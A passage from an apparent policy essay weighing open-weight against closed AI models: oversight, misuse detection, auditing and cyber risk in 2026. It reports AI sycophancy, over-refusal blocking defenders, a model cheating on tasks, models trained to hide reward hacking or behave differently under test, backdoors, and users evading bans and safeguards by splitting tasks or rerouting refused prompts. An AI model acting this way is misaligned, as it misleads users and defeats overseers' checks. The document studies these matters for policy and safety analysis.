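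The expectation about users is the weakest part. Suppose the woman with the elderly mother grows tired of a model's repeated questions about her promise and wants a model that agrees with her. On ChatGPT, she can ask it to stop. OpenAI's rules let a model's tone change over a conversation, but the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction, so that she knows what she has changed. If she runs a downloaded model, she can collect a few hundred examples in which the agreeable answer is preferred and use them to train the model to stop challenging her. She may see no reminder of this in later conversations, and a brother who uses the same copy may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

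She may have good reasons. Perhaps she has thought about the matter for a year and needs comfort, or the model's questions are all based on a secular outlook she doesn't share. Openness lets her act on those reasons, and would also let her build a sterner adviser than any company would sell. It gives her more control, but whether she becomes more reflective depends on how she uses it.

Closed products can fail in the same way without the user choosing it. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, which OpenAI attributed to how it had weighted feedback signals in training. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and training rewards high ratings, a model learns to agree. Ahmed and colleagues note that the behaviour contradicted OpenAI's own specification. Publishing the specification had helped, because critics could hold the company to it. But they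 could not examine the feedback data or the rewards, and OpenAI said little more about how it tested behaviour until much later.

Open release of GPT-4o would have let outsiders study its sycophancy and train it out of the model. Any developer that wants its models to be popular would still have been tempted to make them please users. OpenAI could also reduce the problem for all its users at once by changing the system prompt, whereas anyone running a downloaded copy would have had to learn of the problem and want to fix it.

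There is no direct evidence on how openness affects users' reflection. Kim and colleagues sorted apps by their features rather than by whether the underlying models were open, Neumann and colleagues asked people what they wanted to know about prompts, and Lee and Law's study used no AI. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to one of three versions of the same model: one with fixed settings, one whose values and prompt they could read, and one whose values and prompt they could also change. Researchers could then ask each person to state the best case against their own view, and check six months later whether they still endorsed the decisions they had made with the model's help.

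## Safety oversight: watching users and checking developers

People on both sides of the argument about open release say they want more oversight, but they often mean different things by it. Some mean detecting and stopping harmful use of a model, while others mean having outsiders check what a developer has built and whether its claims are true. Publishing a model's weights makes it much harder to watch users but much easier to check the developer.

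The top five rows of this table concern users, and the bottom four concern the developer.

| Task | Closed model on its developer's service | Open-weight model on a hosting service | Downloaded weights on the user's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log requests | Developer | Host | Only the user |
| Filter requests and answers | Developer | Host | Only if the user installs a filter |
| Ban an account | Developer | Host, but the user can try another | Nobody |
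| Repair a fault | Developer, for everyone at once | Each host separately | Each user separately |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Each host separately | Nobody |
| Test behaviour independently | Anyone with an account, within the terms of service | Anyone | Anyone |
| Repeat a test on identical weights | Only while the developer keeps that version | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone |
| Inspect or alter the internals | People the developer admits | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with the hardware |
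| Trace behaviour to its training | People the developer admits | Anyone, if the training data is public | Anyone, if the training data is public |

The middle column matters because most people use the largest open models through a hosting company, which could keep logs and close accounts. But each host sees only its own customers, and a banned customer can move to a more lenient host. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that people who have the weights can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody monitors them. The users most able to afford to run the largest models this way include state agencies and well-funded criminals, who are also the most important to monitor.

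### How a provider catches misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is an unusually detailed record of this work. It covers operations the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence campaigns, six weapons cases and five cases of worrying biological research. It also accuses seven Chinese laboratories of covertly training their models on Claude's answers.

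In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application, which led to an investigation. The proposed experiments would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus better at spreading and at evading immunity. It was unclear from the text alone whether this was dangerous, since similar research could help to develop a vaccine. But the work was to take place at a military research institute, and investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The company banned the linked accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay network, and informed other AI laboratories and government authorities.

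Account details provide other clues, such as disposable email addresses, shared network connections and payment cards. Outside organisations also provide tips. A group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted Anthropic to fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Some users reveal their own affiliations. Operators in Iran tried to hide by using foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, but repeatedly named their institutions while talking to Claude.

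A provider can also see patterns across many conversations that are not visible in any single one. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and they talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so a filter that checked them one at a time was unlikely to flag them.

A model's provider may see a propaganda operation earlier than anyone else, because it may see the planning and drafts before anything is posted on a social network. Anthropic says it disrupted one operation, which it traced to a French advertising agency, before the operation could build a real audience. By then, the operation had already published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites.

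### What monitoring misses

Much of the misuse in Anthropic's report went on for some time before the company stopped it. A former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. Since the report covers disruptions from December onwards, Anthropic removed the account at least two months after the vote. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, so the traffic was mixed in with the keys' owners' own. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media.

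Banned users also come back. The operator of the platform for virologists regained access within days. The platform's developer then changed its software so that biology prompts Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change.

Others hide their purpose by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. Engineers in northern Yemen did this while using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours was asking Claude why. By the time the group was banned, it had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. The safeguards were also inconsistent in a Chinese case, where Claude refused to process a police report on suppressing dissent but, after further prompting,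 wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

A case in Mali shows the limits of banning users. A consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, and removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers on people. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban had no effect on the finished platform because it runs local models on the agency's own computers.

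Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so we can't tell from them what share of misuse it catches. The company also sells closed models, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise the value of monitoring by providers. Its report is more credible because it includes so many failures, and there is some evidence that the safeguards limit what users can get. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on stronger models blocked such work. Both models were weak by 2026 standards, and Anthropic judges that this limited Claude's help mostly to clerical tasks. The overall benefit of such barriers depends on what the same person could get from an open-weight model.

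### What it costs everyone else

Monitoring also catches people who are doing nothing wrong, as Fable 5's new classifier did when it blocked harmless coding requests. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (July 2026) reported that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese open-weight model to fight off an intruder after a commercial model refused to help. Instructions for analysing an attack look much like instructions for carrying one out, so a provider that can't tell them apart will sometimes refuse to help defenders.

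Biology has the same problem. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its five cases meant harm. It banned the two who were redesigning toxins or building an atlas of venoms because they had broken its regional rules. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It had to examine what the scientists were doing to learn this.

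To investigate misuse, a provider has to be able to read its customers' work. Anthropic was able to report that one user had loaded footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in the Chinese city of Chengdu. According to Anthropic, the user had never signed up for Claude and thought Moonshot's Kimi was answering, but Moonshot had passed the request to Claude without telling them.

Some services promise "zero data retention", meaning that they don't store what customers send. A law firm may insist on this to protect its clients, but the platform for virologists used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic concludes that providers should offer advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have verified, and should keep some record of what those users do. Open weights on a private computer give the law firm and the virologists the same complete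 confidentiality, and no release policy can limit this privacy to people who deserve it.

Moonshot's conduct, if Anthropic describes it correctly, also shows why someone needs to check developers. Anthropic says it counted almost 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude in ten days. Anthropic is accusing a competitor on the basis of its own logs, but because Kimi's weights are open, outsiders can look for signs of this themselves by sending the same prompts to Moonshot's service and to a downloaded copy. Persistent differences between the answers would not prove that Claude was answering, since the service might use a different system prompt, but they would justify asking Moonshot for an explanation. Customers of a closed model can't make this comparison because they have no copy to test.

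### What testers learn at each level of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access for auditors. With "black-box" access, auditors can only send queries and read the answers. With "white-box" access, they can inspect the model's weights and internal computations. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

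Queries work well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If a model misbehaves on a share $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ independent test queries reveal at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model fails once in 100,000 requests, testers need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A service that handles a billion requests a day would produce about 10,000 such failures daily. If someone has trained the model to misbehave only after a secret phrase, random queries will almost certainly never trigger the misbehaviour.

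Testers who have the weights can search more efficiently for prompts that produce harmful answers, because they can calculate how each small change to a prompt would alter the probability of such an answer and follow the most promising changes. They can also fine-tune the model briefly to check for abilities it normally conceals, or record its internal activity while it answers and look for patterns that accompany deception.

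Auditors can also use training records to find out whether a developer intended a model's behaviour. If a model praises its developer's products, an auditor needs the reward rules and training data to tell whether the company deliberately rewarded the praise or the model learned it from advertisements.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic that compared teams with different access to a model. The researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden aim without knowing what it was. The three teams with the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. Results from four teams are weak evidence. The training data also contained unusually direct clues,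 because the researchers had used documents describing the flaws, and a real developer with something to hide would leave fewer.

### Findings that needed the weights

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper that argues for a path between fully open and fully closed release, credits open-weight models with enabling breakthrough research. One good example from safety research began with a closed model. Early in 2025, researchers used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model unexpectedly began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code as well, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. They could discover this with queries and the fine-tuning service, but could not use them to find out what had changed inside the model.

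Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the cause in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced the misbehaviour with only nine rank-1 corrections. They compared the model's internal activity during good and bad answers and extracted a single direction that separated them. When they removed that direction from the model's computations, most of the misbehaviour disappeared, even in copies fine-tuned on different data. Researchers at OpenAI found related features inside GPT-4o, but they had its weights because they worked there.

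Open weights also helped researchers study models that behave well only when they detect a test, which undermines every test that relies on queries. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained an open-weight Nvidia model to write code differently during tests. They then added a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity, which made it behave as it would in ordinary use even when the prompt contained signs of a test. They had derived that pattern from the model before training it to recognise tests, so an auditor might be able to use this method on a model whose training is unknown.

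Rager and colleagues likewise relied on downloaded weights when they compared R1 1776's censorship before and after compression.

All these experiments used models well below the best of their time, and it is uncertain how far the results carry over to the strongest closed models. The methods carry over more easily, and developers of closed models can read about them in the papers and apply them to their own systems.

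### How much developers disclose

Open weights do not directly show how a company chose its data, tested for danger or responded to incidents. The best regular measure of what companies disclose about such matters is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026), scores 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they publish about their main models.

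The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because of new questions and newly included companies, but some firms also published less. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay, according to Stanford University (2025).

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the five developers with open weights scored higher than the eight with closed weights, both overall and in every broad category. Much of this lead comes from IBM, whose score of 95 was the highest of all and contributes 19 points to the open group's average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls DeepSeek and Meta, the better-known open developers, quite opaque. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Ten of the 13 companies, some open and some closed, disclosed none of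 the key facts about their environmental impact.

Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, releasing weights will not change that incentive. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) adds that developers increasingly share information privately, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage this. As a result, regulators may know more about a model than before, while journalists and academics know less.

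### Do many eyes make models safe?

Defenders of open release often borrow an argument from open-source software. In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if many people can read a program, one of them will spot what is wrong and another will know how to fix it. They argue that public AI models will become safer in the same way, because thousands of outsiders can find and repair their faults.

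The argument assumes that people can understand the weights they inspect. A programmer can see from a line of code that it never checks the length of its input, but nobody can read a single weight this way, because its meaning depends on billions of others. Interpretability research such as that of Soligo and colleagues recovers some of the structure in a model but is far from explaining it fully. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide a backdoor in a model that no feasible number of queries will reveal. In certain simple networks, the backdoor can be hidden even from people with full access to the weights. The proof doesn't show that anyone has done this to a large language model, but it does show that publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that others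 can find a backdoor in it.

Someone also has to inspect what is released, and even in ordinary software this often fails. The Heartbleed flaw sat for about two years in the public code of OpenSSL, an encryption program that much of the web relied on, before anyone reported it in 2014. For AI models, a few organisations with money and specialist staff do most of the inspection. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a security firm, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and caught it cheating to reach correct answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing the earlier GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, 22 days after its release (CAISI, 2026). It could download the model without anyone's permission. Prominent models are therefore examined by several groups of experts, but most of the hundreds of thousands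 of derivative models on Hugging Face get no expert review.

A repair then has to reach the people who use the model. Perplexity's fix for the fault that Rager and colleagues had found helped customers of its service, but it could not change copies that other people had already compressed. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, because programs can install updates automatically and a patch usually changes only a few lines. A retrained model may behave differently in ways unrelated to the fault, so careful users have a reason to keep the old version.

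Users' motives matter even more. The owner of a web server wants the patch for Heartbleed because the flaw exposes the owner's data, but someone who uses a model to plan attacks does not want a repaired copy that refuses. The many-eyes argument is therefore fairly strong for faults that hurt a model's users, such as bias or careless code, but weak for faults that let users hurt other people.

### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

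SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, tested GLM-5.2 in 2026. The model was only a few months behind the leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The developer of GLM-5.2, Z.ai, had published no safety framework for the model and did not answer a reporter's questions.

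SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Open weights do not necessarily lead to weak safety practice, however. In Nous Research's comparison, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss refused more than any closed model did. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse, run more tests and published the results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's safeguards and security as mixed. It may resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, better than other Chinese open models, although people who host it themselves can bypass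 its safeguards. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix those models for all users.

The evaluation also exposed a drawback of closed models. SaferAI could fully measure GLM-5.2's hacking ability, but Claude's refusals interfered with the same measurement. A safeguard that stops attackers also stops independent testers, unless the developer gives them a version of the model without it.

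Z.ai was more careful with its next release, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on the safeguarded Claude models the researchers tried. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat their tests on it.

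### Letting outsiders into closed models

Supporters of closed models can reasonably argue that outsiders can check developers without open weights, because a company can give selected auditors deep access and still keep the weights from everyone else. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including secure rooms on the developer's premises, contracts with penalties for leaks, and an interface that runs an auditor's analysis on the developer's computers.

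With such an interface, an auditor who wants to know whether a model can detect that it is being tested would write a program that gives the model 10,000 prompts, half of them tests, records its internal activity, and looks for a pattern that separates the two halves. The program would run on the developer's computers, which would return only the results. A cap on outgoing data protects the weights. At 10 megabytes a day, secretly copying out a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 terabytes, would take about 770 years. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer had run the program on the model its customers use, though hardware-signed attestation could help verify this.

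Governments already test closed models, though often with less access than this. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, including some open ones. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but also found that some safeguards are improving. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as to break those of another model released six months earlier.

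But AISI says that it does not aim to compare specific models or developers, so readers of its trends report learn that every system had weaknesses but not how the chatbot they use performed. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 names the model and gives its results. A tester who relies on a company's cooperation has reason to be discreet, because the company can decline to invite the tester back. Outsiders who download weights can publish whatever they find, and others can repeat the work. Secure access would be a better substitute for open weights if someone other than the developer chose the auditors and the auditors could publish their findings after a fixed period for fixing problems.

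Secure access may be the only way for auditors to examine the strongest systems. Laboratories train and use models that they have not released, and some of these will never reach the public. Outsiders cannot study these models directly through open weights or tests of commercial products, so companies would have to let auditors in while still deciding what to do with the models.

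## Misuse: how much risk open weights add

When developers publish a model's weights, they give up the power to monitor its users and ban the dangerous ones. How much harm follows depends on what those users could have done anyway. A gang that already breaks into hospitals with stolen passwords gains little from a free model that can do the same, but it might gain a lot from one that finds flaws nobody knew about. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible:

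$$\text{marginal risk} = \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{release}] - \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{no release}]$$

Here $H$ is the total harm and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The result is negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers. Only one of the two situations occurs, so researchers have to estimate the harm in the other.

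### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Suppose a government fears that a new open model will help ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, to attack hospitals. It would go through six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The government says who would misuse the model, how, and against whom, since "hacking" covers too many activities to assess together.
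2. Measure the existing risk. Gangs attacked hospitals before they had language models, and the new model is not to blame for those attacks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Hospitals keep backups, software companies issue updates, and police sometimes arrest gang members.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Researchers compare what a gang can do with the open model and what it can do with search engines, ordinary hacking software and whatever closed models it can reach.
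5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. If the same model helps software companies find flaws first, much of the added risk may disappear.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that the gang has the chips and skill to run the model.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research available in 2024 was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also attributed some disagreements to researchers working on different steps. For example, one researcher might correctly show that a model writes convincing fraudulent emails, while another correctly shows that spam filters would catch them.

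Comparing each model with those already available can miss the build-up of risk, because every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each raise the gangs' success rate by 5%, the rate ends up 63% higher ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$), though each developer could truthfully say its own model had changed little. Governments therefore need to track the total risk as well as the amount each release adds.

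### Releases that nobody can undo

A small estimated risk is more worrying when nobody can reverse the decision that creates it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that criminals will find an unforeseen use for a model and do $60 million of damage a month with it. If a company hosts the model and takes a month to notice and withdraw it, the expected damage is $6 million. If the weights are public and defences take a year to catch up, the expected damage is $72 million. The two models look equally safe on the day of release because each has a nine in ten chance of causing no such damage.

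A model's abilities can also grow after its release, because people fine-tune it and write better software to direct it. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, who led work on AI security at Meta, expects governments to train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi further and turn them into cyber weapons. A test on the day of release cannot measure what a model will be able to do after that training.

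That open weights can't be withdrawn matters less if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, because withdrawing the first would give defenders only a few more weeks. The developer's decision to release matters far more if the model is well ahead of every other open one.

### The lag as preparation time

Closed models have usually reached each new level of hacking ability first, so defenders who can use them have some time to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model of the same ability. Anthropic tried to use this period in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

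In July 2026 the British government's AISI published its first measurement of the lag between proprietary and open-weight models. It gave models 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. A technically minded beginner could usually solve 18 of the tasks, while eight called for more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

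AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because there are fewer simulated networks than tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

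Together the tests give a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer figure rests on only two open models. AISI also warned that the figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The open models were also much cheaper. One attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

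The US government's CAISI reached a similar result when it assessed GLM-5.2 that month, judging the model to be as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and scores how far the model gets towards taking control. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

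CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it can mislead when assessing the risk from criminals, who seldom have access to such versions. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that came without a stated bad purpose. A criminal may get more from an open model that complies than from a stronger closed model that refuses, so for criminals, open models could lag closed ones by less than the published figures, or not at all.

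### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes tested the model together and published their results on July 23, so governments had at least a rough measure of its hacking ability before anyone could download it.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe result, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5.

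Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could break into small, weakly defended company systems without human help, provided that someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. But The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences, though many small companies also have few defences. The designers also made sure that a route through the network existed, which may not be true of a real company.

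Four closed models on public sale had already completed the same attack, two of them in six or seven out of ten attempts. Kimi K3 therefore added little to what AI could do, but it let more people use that capability without a provider watching. In the tests, it attempted every attack despite its safeguards.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had deliberately trained to find software flaws. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, during which only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders. According to Axios, the company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offered to have one scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. It also acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or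 used them.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The researcher saw the delay as a sign of more sophisticated risk management in China. The article lists three protections that Z.ai had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. People who download the weights get only the protection from training.

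Z.ai's own tests suggested that GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws in code than at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm such flaws, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. But when the models had to build working attacks within six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

The cost of running the largest open models keeps many people from misusing them privately, but it is a much smaller obstacle for GLM-5.3, whose weights came out at the end of August under the MIT licence. The model has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on three data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. At $3 an hour per chip, running the model costs $9 an hour, compared with $60 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

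On September 17, CAISI published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's report followed on September 29. Fasano and colleagues reported the weak safeguards described earlier and also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous to sell to the public. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases, Mythos Preview in 6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 in none.

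Other testers also recorded a large improvement, so the evidence does not rest only on Anthropic, which sells closed models and had reason to stress the danger of an open one. The AI security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of its 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In an evaluation published on October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

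The ExploitBench scores show how quickly open models improved over one summer:

| Model | Release | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026, open | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026, open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in Baptista and Chen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026, closed | 78.0% | Z.ai, in Baptista and Chen |

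These testers set up the benchmark differently, so small differences between rows mean little. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, the lag on that skill was just under five months, and the period Project Glasswing had given defenders was over by September. Barry's estimate of six to seven months, which combines several hacking tests, would extend that period to October or November.

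Finding 10,000 flaws early protects people only if software makers deliver the fixes quickly and users install them. Software makers often publish a fix in their code before they send it to users, and Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of the delay. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A five-month lead helps protect a browser that updates itself in days, but it may not help at all with hospital equipment that gets an update once a year.

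### Whether the predicted attacks came

In April, some people expected disaster if a model like Mythos Preview became freely available. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Nathan Lambert dismissed much of the alarm that month in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, though he found an open model with this level of hacking ability a harder case than earlier scares.

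Lambert posted about the subject again on October 6. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Blanco's summary of the post (*GLM-5.3*, 2026). Lambert argued that the people warning about open weights had in effect made a testable prediction, and that the evidence so far was against them. Lambert wrote that if someone had accidentally published Mythos itself in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk.

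Five weeks without an attributed attack is fairly weak evidence. Victims can take months to discover a break-in, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with a provider. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that criminals were or were not using GLM-5.3 for serious attacks, and that such use would have a 20% chance of becoming public within five weeks. After five weeks of silence, that person should lower the probability from 50% only to

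$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%$$

The lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence against the most dramatic predictions than against milder ones. People would have noticed an attack that shut down hospitals or power stations across a country, even if nobody knew which model the attackers had used.

Later in October, software makers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted to being "nervous about it". He doubted whether "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack. An attacker with a working browser exploit, for example, still has to get victims to visit a specific website.

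On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. This is better evidence that attacks have increased than a wave of disclosures, since defenders using AI also find flaws and announce them once they have a fix. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

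Open models therefore contributed to the rise, but nobody has published figures that separate their share from that of resold access. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights in the last days of August, but it also fits other causes, including stronger closed models and better software for directing them. Earlier in August, the security company Dream had found "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Such agents are programs that direct a model, and the model itself may or may not have had open weights.

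According to the centre, the added harm so far has been more attacks of a familiar kind. This is closer to what Lambert predicted than to a disaster, but it still does real damage, especially to organisations that have neglected ordinary security. One would expect more attacks given the prices AISI measured, because a cheap model lets an attacker try many more targets.

### The industry letter and Amodei's answer

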